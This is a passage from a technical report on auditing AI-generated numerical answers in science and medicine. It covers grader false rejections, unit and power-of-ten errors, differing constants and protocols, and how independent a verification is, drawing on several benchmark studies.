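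One audit in the review examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the mistaken rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, and the grader rejects every wrong answer and one in ten of the right ones. It then rejects 19 answers, of which 9, or 47%, are correct. With the same grader, this percentage would be higher for a model that got more problems right.

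To find which differences cause the trouble, Xin rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to the four checkers. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. In the default set-up of one widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the number could be enough to cause one. One checker accepted none of the answers written in scientific notation, while another accepted all of them. Because the rewrites were deliberate, these rates don't show how often real answers run into the problem. It is still worth testing a checker before using it on a value such as 1.00 × 10¹³.

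Rounding can cause the same kind of false rejection, as it did in Prejzner's study of compressed models. On EngTrace, the five best models gave 126 answers that the grader marked fully incorrect. In 38 of these cases, the question had specified the number of digits and the answer was within 0.2% of the target. Those answers were wrong under the terms of the question, but an auditor looking for scientific mistakes would class them separately from wrong formulas.

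Testing a grader on known cases can reveal many of these faults. Nusrat shifted reference answers by 0.9 and 1.1 times the width of the band, 9,000 times each, and confirmed that the grader accepted every answer shifted by 0.9 and rejected every answer shifted by 1.1. A trial run on four models was still necessary, because reading every failure of the three strongest by hand revealed three faults in how the grader read answers. Earlier versions of the grader had misread formats such as "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" means aluminium.

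If a fault in the grader is discovered only after testing has begun, corrected scores can be reported alongside the original ones. Prejzner's grader required the answer as text, so it failed models that returned the correct 46.4 as a plain number. Prejzner kept the original scores and added a second set that accepted answers if only their format was wrong. In 31 other cases, one model made the same formatting mistake but also gave a wrong value, such as 59 instead of 46.4, so those answers failed in both sets.

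## Unit and power-of-ten mistakes

A unit mistake usually produces an error far above 5%, which is more than most graders allow. For example, an energy left in kilojoules where the formula needs joules is a thousand times too small. Nearly any grading rule will reject such an answer, so the auditor mainly has to find the cause, which is often visible in the units on the page.

### Carrying units through a calculation

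In *dimensional analysis*, the auditor attaches a unit to every number, multiplies and divides the units along with the numbers, and compares the resulting unit with the one given in the solution. Quantities can be added or subtracted only if they have the same unit. An exponent, or the quantity inside a logarithm, must be a pure number, so all its units have to cancel.

| Step in the rate-constant problem | Units going in | Unit coming out |
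|---|---|---|
| RT | J/(mol K) × K | J/mol |
| Ea/RT | (J/mol) / (J/mol) | none |
| k = A exp(−Ea/RT) | 1/s × none | 1/s |
| Half-life = ln 2 / k | none / (1/s) | s |

The next table shows the results when a solver leaves the activation energy in kilojoules, leaves the temperature in Celsius, or uses R in calories (1.9872 cal/(mol K)) with an activation energy in joules.

| Mistake | Units left in the exponent | Exponent | k per second | Half-life |
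|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 30.25 | 0.725 | 0.956 s |
| Ea = 75.0 kJ/mol with R in joules | kJ/J | 0.03025 | 9.70 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ s |
| T = 25 °C | K/°C | 360.8 | 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴³ s |
| R in calories with Ea in joules | J/cal | 126.6 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴² | 6.6 × 10⁴¹ s |

Each mistake leaves two units in the exponent that don't cancel. The auditor has to compare the units themselves, because comparing only dimensions would miss all three mistakes. Joules, kilojoules and calories all measure energy, and both temperature scales measure temperature.

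The size of the result is enough to expose the Celsius and calorie mistakes, because both imply that the substance would take longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, to break down. The kilojoule mistake is easier to miss because some very fast processes do have rate constants near 10¹² per second. But it makes k only 3% lower than A, and a barrier of 75 kJ/mol should lower k far more than that.

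Other mix-ups give believable values. If a solver takes the activation energy as 17.9 kcal/mol, converts it to calories and then divides by RT in joules, the exponent is 7.22 and k is 7.3 × 10⁹ per second. A reader could easily accept that rate constant for a fast reaction, so the auditor would have to check the units to find the mistake.

### Mistakes that units don't show

Dimensional analysis can't detect a wrong pure number. Using 1/k for the half-life instead of ln 2 / k still gives an answer in seconds. Several common mix-ups have the same effect:

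- Degrees and radians both count as pure numbers. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but the sine of 30 radians is −0.988.
- A frequency of 50 cycles per second is 314 radians per second, and both reduce to 1/s.
- Natural and base-10 logarithms differ by a factor of 2.303. Writing 10^(−30.25) instead of exp(−30.25) gives the substance a half-life of about four billion years, in the correct unit.
- The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, are both joules per kilogram. The gray measures absorbed energy. The sievert weights that energy by the harm it does, with a factor of 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles. Nusrat's grader for MedPhysBench treats these two as different quantities.

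A conversion can also have the right unit but the wrong number. If a solver writes 75.0 kJ as 7,500 J instead of 75,000 J, all the later units still cancel, but k comes out as 4.9 × 10¹¹ per second. A checker has to redo the conversion to find the mistake.

### Software that carries units

Pint, a Python library, stores a unit with each number and combines the units whenever the program combines the numbers. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists similar packages for other languages, including Unitful.jl for Julia and Boost.Units for C++.

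Some tools check units before a program runs. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of subtracting mass times acceleration from a force. The compiler accepts this because a newton is a kg m/s². If the programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration, the product is in kg m/s, and the compiler rejects the subtraction.

Celsius needs special treatment because converting a reading to kelvin means adding 273.15, not multiplying by a factor. By default, Pint raises an error if a user multiplies a Celsius reading by another quantity without converting it first. A temperature difference has the same value in both units, so adding 273.15 to it is a mistake. A solver who turns a rise of 12.6 °C into 285.75 K will calculate about 23 times too much heat.

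Using the wrong temperature scale can also cause an error when all the units cancel. Radiation detectors need a correction for air temperature, which in the American calibration protocol is (273.2 + T) / (273.2 + 22), with T in °C. One of the mistakes on Nusrat's list is to write T / 22 instead. At 24.1 °C, the correct factor is 1.007 and the wrong one is 1.095. The result is only about 9% too high, an unusually small error for a unit mistake.

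Developers have begun to apply such tools to model-written text. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a program that recomputes each step of a solution and uses Pint to compare the units. The program rules out wrong arithmetic and mismatched units in the steps it covers, but can't guarantee that the science is right. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) checks quantities in a summary against those in the source. It compares their dimensions first and then their sizes on a logarithmic scale, because two lengths can differ by a factor of a thousand and still have the same dimension.

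These tools need someone to state the units. The code a model writes for a calculation often contains numbers without units, and an interpreter will run it with 75.0 in place of 75,000 without reporting an error.

### Centimetres reported as metres

A model can work through a problem correctly and then put the wrong unit on the answer. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a problem expresses its quantities differently. In 1,000 problems, it gave the lengths or volumes in a smaller unit, such as centimetres, but still asked for the answer in the original unit.

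Four of the five systems tested, all of them open models, answered at least 97% of these correctly. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, answered 69.9% correctly, down from 98.0% with the original units. Of its 301 errors, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000.

In one problem, the model had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. An auditor who rechecked only the multiplication would miss this mistake, but could find it by following the unit from one line to the next.

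The errors would be expected if Mistral kept the number in the small unit but labelled it with the unit the question asked for, although Atta-Duncan notes that we can't tell from the output what happened inside the model. Two of the four problem types produced 253 of the 265 errors, while Mistral got 98% right when it only had to add volumes. Mistral ran with reasoning switched off, and the other systems did much better, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general.

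One way to look for such mistakes is to ask the same question in different units and compare the answers. Atta-Duncan tried a version of this on 120 problems, with three forms of each that varied the units or the way the numbers were written. The answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 comparisons, but only one disagreement pointed to a real error. The models made almost no errors on these problems, though, so the check had few to catch.

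### A square root taken twice or not at all

A similar problem arises when two parts of a system might each do a conversion. Physicists looking for dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, publish limits on the coupling, a number that expresses how strongly a hypothetical particle could interact with ordinary matter. Some papers plot the coupling, others its square, and others a related quantity such as a decay rate.

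Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, describe a system that uses language models to read dark matter constraint curves and prepare them for a shared collection. One paper plotted the square of a coupling, so the system had to take a square root. In an early version, either the model or the conversion code could do this, and sometimes both did or neither did. Yuan and Ramanathan put the resulting errors at about eight orders of magnitude, though the exact size depends on the coupling. For a coupling of 10⁻⁸, skipping the root gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is eight orders too small, and taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, four orders too large.

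They solved this by requiring the model to return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity. A single reviewed set of rules then converts the values once. After this change, the values from the same paper were within about 10% of the reference curve.

The model can still convert the values itself but label them as squared, so the code checks whether they are plausible for the named quantity. These couplings are far below 1, so their squares are much smaller. If a curve is labeled as squared but its values lie in the normal range for an unsquared coupling, the code treats the label as wrong and does not take the square root. In one case, this kept a curve within about 15% of the reference and avoided an error of six orders of magnitude.

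The plausibility check overrode the model's description in three papers. Two of the resulting values were within a factor of 1.6 of the reference, but the third was still wrong by more than three orders of magnitude because of a separate error in reading the curve. The check works only when the two ranges are far apart. For couplings near 1, squaring changes the value too little to tell from its size whether the model returned the coupling or its square.

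Another solution is to have the model check its own conversions. In a newer version, an agent (a model that can run code and revise its work) reads the paper, does the conversion and checks the result against values quoted in the text. With the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's curves met the standard for coverage and accuracy, compared with 20.9% for the system with fixed rules. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from letting the model do the conversion.

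### Changing units partway through

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one test they planted a wrong arithmetic result, and in another they changed the unit, for example by writing 14,400 seconds where the original solution had 240 minutes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models and the average of all 13.

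| Model | Wrong arithmetic result | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Average of all 13 models | −18 | −9 |

The arithmetic errors reduced accuracy more on average, mainly because small models carried them forward. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, the changed unit reduced accuracy at least as much, but each test had only 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

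The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because 14,400 seconds equals 240 minutes. The changed unit tests whether a model converts back when needed, not whether it can find a wrong value. GPT-4o mini continued in seconds and answered "9,600 seconds" when the answer should have been in minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with these results because some questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit.

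### Tenfold slips in the strongest models

A model can be wrong by a factor of ten without confusing any units. In MedPhysBench, the four best models gave only nine calculation answers that the grader marked wrong, and three of those had the decimal point in the wrong place. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a radiation dose of 0.07499 Gy instead of 0.7499 Gy. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 6.828 Gy instead of 0.6828 Gy, and 13.32 Gy instead of 1.332 Gy. Claude Fable 5.1 made the same mistake as Opus on the problem with the 1.332 Gy answer.

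All of them occurred in the same kind of calculation, the calibration of a treatment beam. The solver multiplies a detector reading in nanocoulombs by a coefficient in grays per coulomb. With values from one of the public problems, the main product is

15.202 × 10⁻⁹ C × 5.325 × 10⁷ Gy/C = 0.8095 Gy

The powers of ten combine to 10⁻², and an exponent off by one makes the dose ten times too large or too small. Nusrat classifies these errors as arithmetic because the models used the right units but got the product wrong. The four models made only three such errors in 2,100 answers, but a single one would make a beam calibration useless.

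### Using the ratio to find the cause

An auditor can often identify a unit mistake by dividing the printed value by the recomputed one. If the ratio or its inverse matches a known conversion factor, the mistake may be in that conversion.

| Ratio | Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | A wrong prefix, a wrong label or a misplaced decimal point | 3,630 m instead of 36.3 m |
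| 2.303 | Natural and base-10 logarithms | 4.605 instead of 2 for the base-10 logarithm of 100 |
| 3.6 | Metres per second and kilometres per hour | 90 m/s instead of 25 m/s |
| 4.184 | Calories and joules | An exponent of 126.6 instead of 30.25 |
| 2π, or 6.283 | Cycles and radians | 314 cycles per second instead of 50 |
| 57.30 | Degrees and radians | 30 radians instead of 0.524 |

The auditor should take the ratio of the printed and correct values at the first line where they differ, because later steps can hide the factor. In the calorie mistake, the printed k is about 10⁴² times too small, which doesn't help identify the error, but the exponent is too large by a factor of 4.184, the number of joules in a calorie. If the solution prints only k, the auditor can recover the exponent as ln(A/k).

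Some mistakes produce an error factor that varies with the value. Leaving a temperature in Celsius makes the exponent too large by a factor of (T + 273.15) / T, which is 11.9 at 25 °C and 3.7 at 100 °C. A missing square root gives a different ratio for every value, so the auditor should also test whether the printed number is the square or the square root of the expected one.

A match with a factor in the table suggests the cause of an error but doesn't prove it, because matches also occur by chance. If errors with unrelated causes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the right value, about 2% would fall within 1% of some factor in the table or its inverse. Accepting matches within 10% would raise the share to about a fifth. The ratio should therefore agree with the factor as closely as the rounding of the two values allows.

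Nusrat's results show that a wrong answer can match the value expected from a particular error even when that error was not made. Ten of GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations gave the values expected from using a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of 22 °C, but only three had used 20 °C. All ten contained the two opposing errors described earlier, which together changed the dose by about as much as the wrong temperature would.

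Automatically correcting a value because of a match is even riskier. Yuan and Ramanathan's fixed-rule system can repair some prefix errors, such as a mass in GeV (a billion electronvolts) labelled as eV. It turns this repair off when it is unclear which quantity the paper plotted, because a correctly plotted squared coupling could look like a prefix error and be rescaled.

When the ratio is a power of ten, recomputing the line can show whether the mistake is in the units or the arithmetic. The carpenter's multiplication is correct, so the mistake must be in the conversion from centimetres to metres. In a beam calibration with a misplaced decimal point, the inputs and units are right but the product is wrong.

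### How common unit mistakes are

Engineers read 137 wrong answers for Gull and colleagues, and the majority label was never "unit error". The true number of unit errors may be a little higher, because the engineers looked for wrong formulas first and stopped if they found one. The automatic grader may also have marked some answers as correct when they were off by a conversion factor.

Older results on advanced problems are similar. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 520 graduate-level problems in the physics of solids and liquids. GPT-4o sorted the errors and classified less than 2% as unit errors. In the medical calculations described earlier, unit conversion accounted for 8% of the error labels for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model working without code.

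Models are also good at spotting unit mistakes in other people's work. Nusrat had twelve models check a total of 154 worksheets with a planted unit slip, and they rejected 151. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B also rejected most of the correct worksheets, so their successes are little evidence that they can spot unit mistakes. The five strongest models caught every slip and rejected at most 1.3% of the correct worksheets.

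## Wrong constants and differing conventions

Unlike a unit mistake, a constant that differs from the auditor's may be acceptable. The solver may have rounded it, taken it from an older table or used another definition. The table shows one wrong constant, then an example of each of these differences.

| Case | Solution's value | Auditor's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 W/(m² K⁴) | 5.670374… × 10⁻⁸ W/(m² K⁴) | A factor of 10⁸ |
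| Right constant, low precision | Gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K) | 8.314462… J/(mol K) | 0.006% |
| Older official value | Sackur–Tetrode constant, −1.151693 | −1.151708 | 0.001% |
| Another convention | Volume of a mole of ideal gas at 0 °C, 22.71 litres | 22.41 litres | 1.3% |

The Stefan–Boltzmann constant determines how much heat a surface radiates, and the Sackur–Tetrode constant is used to calculate the entropy of a gas. Both gas volumes are correct. One is for a pressure of 100 kPa and the other for 101.325 kPa (one standard atmosphere), and NIST lists both.

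To tell the cases apart, the auditor can first check whether the recommended value rounds to the printed one. If it does, the solver used a low-precision value, and the effect depends on how much later steps amplify the rounding error. If it doesn't, the auditor can look for the printed value in older official tables and under other definitions or reference conditions. A value that appears in none of these is probably wrong.

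### Where the official values come from

The usual reference for physical constants is the set that CODATA recommends and NIST publishes. According to CODATA's *Mission and objectives*, a task group recalculates all the values together every four years to keep them consistent with one another. The 2022 edition, which uses data up to the end of that year, is still current in December 2026. The task group stops accepting data for the next edition on 31 December and plans to release it in early 2027, so an audit should record which edition it used.

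Using constants from an older edition rarely matters in a worked answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a selection of constants, and none of the measured ones changed by more than four parts in a billion between the 2018 and 2022 editions. Even much older values can be harmless. IUPAC's entry *Sackur–Tetrode constant* still gives the 1986 value of −1.151693, with an uncertainty of 21 in the last two digits, and today's value lies within that range.

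A constant can also stop being exact, as the Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2026) notes for the magnetic permeability of the vacuum. A textbook that gives the permeability as exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷ is out of date, but by NIST's figures the measured value differs by only about one part in eight billion. An auditor who suspects that an answer uses an older value can look for it in NIST's *Older values of the constants*.

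### Correct constants that a program misread

Polat and colleagues asked four models for 35 constants from the 2022 edition. A program compared each answer with the official value. If they differed, the program gave the model the official value and asked again. At first this seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%.

The researchers then read every flagged constant and found that about 23 of roughly 29 apparent errors came from their own software. For example, a model might correctly give the electron charge as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, but the program dropped the exponent and read 1.602176634. When asked again, the model wrote the same value in a plainer format, and the program counted this as a correction. After the researchers fixed the software, accuracy was 95.0% before the correction step and 95.7% after it, a difference that was not significant.

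A few genuine errors remained. Qwen3-235B left out the factor of 10⁻⁸ in the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With the correct value, a perfectly black surface at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre. Without the factor of 10⁻⁸, it would radiate 46 billion. Another answer misstated the Josephson constant, which relates voltage to frequency in superconducting devices, by a factor of a thousand.

The other error the researchers describe is a missing minus sign on the electron g-factor, which relates an electron's magnetism to its spin. NIST lists it as −2.002319…, so the positive number is wrong as an official value, but many textbooks use the positive number and put the minus sign in the formula. In a longer calculation, the auditor would have to check that the sign matches the formula.

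### One quantity with two reference values

The Sackur–Tetrode constant caused a different problem because its value depends on a reference pressure. A gas at lower pressure has more room per particle and therefore a higher entropy. NIST gives −1.151708 at 100 kPa, the modern standard, and −1.164871 at 101.325 kPa, the older one. These values differ by 0.013163, the natural logarithm of 101.325 / 100, so the difference is entirely due to the reference pressure.

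Polat and colleagues had used a reference for the older pressure, so they marked the modern value as wrong. The outdated reference also caused errors in the correction step, where in five cases one of the two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, changed a correct constant to a wrong one. This stopped when the researchers corrected the reference.

The same study found a much larger effect with band gaps. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely and carry a current, usually given in electronvolts (eV). The reference values came from the Materials Project, a database of computed properties, but the models mostly gave experimental values. The checking program flagged 116 answers as errors, and 107 of them (92%) were correct experimental values.

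The computed values differ because of an approximation. Density functional theory calculates a material's properties from the distribution of its electrons, and the database used a common version of it called PBE. A measured gap reflects the energy needed to remove an electron and the energy released by adding one. The calculation takes the gap from energy levels with the number of electrons held fixed, which leaves out part of the gap. Polat and colleagues put the underestimate at 1 to 2 eV. A material with a measured gap of 3.4 eV might appear in the database with 1.9 eV, and a checker that replaced the measured value with the database value would make the answer worse for anyone building a device.

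Accepting either a computed or an experimental value cut the error rate for band gaps from 34.6% to zero. It made little difference for formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Computed and experimental formation energies differ by only 0.11 eV per atom on average, less than the 0.15 eV the checker already allowed. Nine more answers counted as correct, and the error rate fell from 33.7% to 31.3%. Most of the formation-energy errors were therefore real, and accepting a second reference did not hide them.

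### Protocols that disagree

In professional work, conventions often come from a written protocol. The beam calibrations in MedPhysBench follow the American protocol, TG-51, which corrects the detector's reading to air at 22 °C, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) code of practice corrects it to 20 °C.

A reference temperature of either 20 °C or 22 °C gives the right dose if the detector's calibration coefficient refers to the same one. Mixing them changes the dose by a factor of 295.2 / 293.2, or about 0.7%, which exceeds the grader's 0.5% tolerance. Claude Opus 5.5 made this mistake once, using 273.2 + 20 in its working. The question named TG-51 but did not repeat the reference temperature. Nusrat reasonably counts the answer as an error, because TG-51 specifies 22 °C.

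The shielding problems are harder to judge. They follow Report 151 of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which explains how to calculate the thickness of a treatment room's walls. A wall outside the direct beam has to stop radiation that leaks from the machine and radiation that scatters off the patient. The designer calculates a thickness for each and, if the two are close, adds one half-value layer (the thickness that halves the radiation) to the larger.

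The half-value layer depends on the type of radiation, so the designer has to know which one to add. The NCRP's worked examples use the layer for leakage, which penetrates further. MedPhysBench told models to use the layer for whichever radiation needs the thicker wall. Nusrat ran the benchmark's code on a published IAEA example in which scatter needs 738.3 mm and leakage 514.3 mm:

- with the half-value layer for leakage, 738.3 + 99.3 = 837.6 mm
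- with the half-value layer for scatter, 738.3 + 86.7 = 825.0 mm

The 1.5% gap is outside the benchmark's 1% band. Three answers, two from Gemini 4 Argon and one from GPT-6 Luna, followed the NCRP report instead of the rule in the question, and the grader rejected them.

The other dispute concerns the use factor, the fraction of the weekly radiation delivered with the beam pointing in a particular range of directions. The questions don't specify which factor to use for scatter. The NCRP's general equation and the benchmark both use 1, but the NCRP's worked examples for scatter at 30° use 1/4. Using 1/4 made the final wall between 4.8% and 27.9% thinner in the 495 public problems with that angle. Nine answers from six models used 1/4 at 30° and failed.

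Nusrat found both problems after testing the models. He kept the original scores and reported what would change if the grader accepted all 12 disputed answers. Gemini 4 Argon would rise from 99.5% to 100.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 99.7% to 99.8%, and the same 51 of the 66 pairs of models would still differ significantly. For the strongest models, though, four of the nine rejected answers are among these 12, so nearly half of their apparent errors come from the questions.

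### Formulas that come in versions

Formulas, like constants, can go out of date. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked all 55 medical calculators in MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues had regraded step by step. Several have more than one valid version, and a model may use a different version from the one in the answer key. For example, the CKD-EPI equation, which estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, has a 2009 version and a 2021 revision, and the MELD score for liver disease has a successor, MELD 3.0.

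For a man whose blood creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two kidney equations are

2009: 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age

2021: 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

The 2009 version had a factor for Black patients, which the revision removed. For a 53-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0, the 2009 and 2021 equations give 85.5 and 90.0, a difference of 4.9%. For a 70-year-old man with the same creatinine, they give 75.9 and 81.0, a difference of 6.2%. If the benchmark's key used the 2021 equation and a model used the 2009 one, the 5% tolerance would pass the model's answer for the younger man and fail it for the older one. A percentage tolerance is therefore a poor way to handle competing versions.

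The audit also found over 20 errors in the benchmark's own code, including some wrong constants. The 2021 kidney equation used 0.7 instead of 0.9 for men, which would lower the result for the 53-year-old from 90.0 to 66.6. A conversion for bilirubin, which doctors measure to assess the liver, used a molar mass of 548.66 instead of 584.66. This looks like a swap of two neighbouring digits, since the difference of 36.00 is a multiple of nine, as such a swap would produce. An auditor who disagrees with an answer key should check the key's constants too.

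Krohn-Grimberghe's list of error corrections includes replacing the MELD-Na version of the MELD score with the newer MELD 3.0. Under this report's definitions, that is a difference in convention unless the question asked for MELD 3.0.

Giving a model the formula removes doubt about which version to use. When the prompt included the calculator's specification, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. But the model also no longer had to recall the formula, so the gain doesn't show how many of the original errors came from version conflicts.

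### Deciding which conventions to accept

These cases suggest that, before comparing any numbers, the auditor should write down the constants, formula versions and reference conditions that the question fixes. Any documented convention is acceptable where the question leaves the choice open, but an answer that uses a convention the question excludes is wrong, even if that convention is accepted elsewhere.

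| Question | Convention in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the Sackur–Tetrode constant without a pressure | 100 kPa or 101.325 kPa | Accept either |
| Asks for a band gap without naming a method | Experimental value | Accept |
| Asks for the CKD-EPI estimate without a year | 2009 equation | Accept |
| Asks for the 2021 CKD-EPI estimate | 2009 equation | Reject |
| Names TG-51 for a beam calibration | 20 °C | Reject |
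| States which half-value layer to add | The NCRP's choice instead | Reject, and correct the question |
| Gives no use factor for scatter at 30° | 1/4, as in the NCRP's examples | Accept |
| Gives no use factor for scatter at 60° or 90° | 1/4, which no NCRP example uses there | Reject, unless the solution justifies it |

The verdict on the use factor at 30° is more lenient than Nusrat's original grading. The last row describes six more answers, five of them from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Nusrat still counts as errors. He notes that a known distribution of beam directions could justify a lower factor, but the questions don't give a distribution.

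This rule could let an auditor excuse a wrong answer afterwards, because a search through enough conventions may turn up one that matches the printed number by chance. A calculation with five open choices, each with two documented options, has 32 acceptable answers. If these were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between some value and its double, bands of ±1% around them would cover more than 90% of the range, and almost any answer in that range would pass.

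GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations show the danger, since seven of the ten answers that matched a 20 °C reference temperature had not used it.

The objection is a good reason to limit the rule, but not to insist on a single reference value, which would have rejected 107 correct band gaps. One safeguard is to list the acceptable conventions before looking at any answers, as Polat and colleagues recommend. If the auditor discovers a convention only later, they can report both verdicts, as Nusrat did.

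Checking the working is a stronger safeguard. A solution should get credit for a convention only if it uses that convention consistently. The auditor can redo the calculation with the convention and see whether the result matches the printed value to within rounding. This check would have exposed the seven false matches. It doesn't help with values the model recalled, such as a band gap, so for those the main protection is the list made in advance.

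### Writing the constants into the question

People who write questions can avoid most of these disputes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on mathematics and science problems. The model received a reward when its answer matched a reference answer. Some questions depended on an unstated constant. One solver might take the acceleration of gravity as 9.8 m/s² and another as 9.81 m/s². Both are correct roundings of the standard value, 9.80665 m/s², but they give the weight of a 70 kg person as 686 N and 687 N.

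Training could therefore reward a line of reasoning one time and penalise it another. The language models that graded science answers were also inconsistent about whether to accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s. Reflection rewrote the questions to specify the precision, the units and any constants needed.

For questions drawn from online science forums, the company also had a model solve each rewritten question several times. If several attempts agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, that suggested the reference was wrong. A question was still ambiguous if a rejected answer was defensible under another reading. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has learned an outdated constant or formula may use it in every attempt.

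## What makes a recomputation independent

If a model believes that the half-life is 1/k, it will get 1.38 s for the rate-constant problem however often it repeats the calculation. Ten matching answers are then no better evidence than one. How much a match is worth depends on what the two calculations have in common, and they can share any of five things:

- Working: the checker reads the printed steps while judging them.
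- Model: the same system, with the same habits and gaps, does both calculations.
- Specification: both follow one written statement of what to calculate and by which rules.
- Method: both use the same formula.
- Data: both take their inputs and constants from the same place.

An independent recomputation shares no working, method or data with the original. In radiation therapy, the American guidelines TG-114 recommend that hospitals verify every machine setting before treatment with a second calculation that uses its own algorithm and data. Most checks of AI-written solutions are much less independent. The table ranks the usual options from least to most independent.

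| Check | What it shares with the original | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its solution | Everything | Wrong formulas, and slips that later lines repeat |
| The same model solves the problem again | Model, question, data and usually the method | Any mistake the model makes habitually |
| Another model solves the problem | Question, data and often the method | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
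| A program written from the problem alone | Question, data and perhaps the method | A wrong formula or input, executed exactly |
| Another method with other data | Only the definition of the quantity | Errors smaller than the normal disagreement between the methods |

For the rate-constant problem, the check in the last row could be timing the decay of a real sample. A measured half-life near 0.96 s would reveal the 1/k mistake but not a small slip, because the problem gives the activation energy only to the nearest 0.1 kJ/mol, and that rounding alone can change k by 2%. Calculations that share less can legitimately differ more, so the auditor has to allow a wider gap between them.

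### Asking the same model again

Repeating a calculation exposes one-off errors but not errors that recur on every run. Nusrat had five models answer the MedPhysBench calculations a second time, a day after the first run. In the table, two wrong answers count as the same value if they agree to within the tolerance band.

| Model | Wrong in the first run | Wrong again | Wrong again with the same value |
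|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 20 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 58 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91 | 70 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 141 | 106 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 399 | 359 | 90 |

An auditor comparing the two runs would have missed only the errors in the last column, which are 8% to 31% of the first run's errors. GPT-6 Luna had the best score of the five models and the highest share of repeated errors. Perhaps a better model's remaining errors are more likely to recur from run to run, though five models are too few to establish that.

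More reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a model from repeating a mistake. On MedPhysBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance correction for 19 of 20 machine settings. When Nusrat asked again at high reasoning effort, the model solved six of the 20, and the other 14 answers still lacked the correction.

Asking a model to criticise its own answer can make the answer worse, and rereading can't recover a value the model never learned. Polat and colleagues asked four models for chemical data, then told them to critique and revise their answers without any outside source. The error rates for molecular formulas and crystal structures changed by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, the error rate rose from 31% to 38%, as the models changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 35 wrong ones. A more elaborate version, in which the model wrote and answered its own test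 questions before revising, did no better.

### Asking another model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of checker: the model that gave the answer, another model from the same family and a model from a different family. It tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured the *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if 70% of all the answers are right and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

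The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from a model in the same family. This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

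Choosing a model from another family doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes an analysis of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that both answer wrongly would match a third of the time by chance. The models in the analysis matched considerably more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

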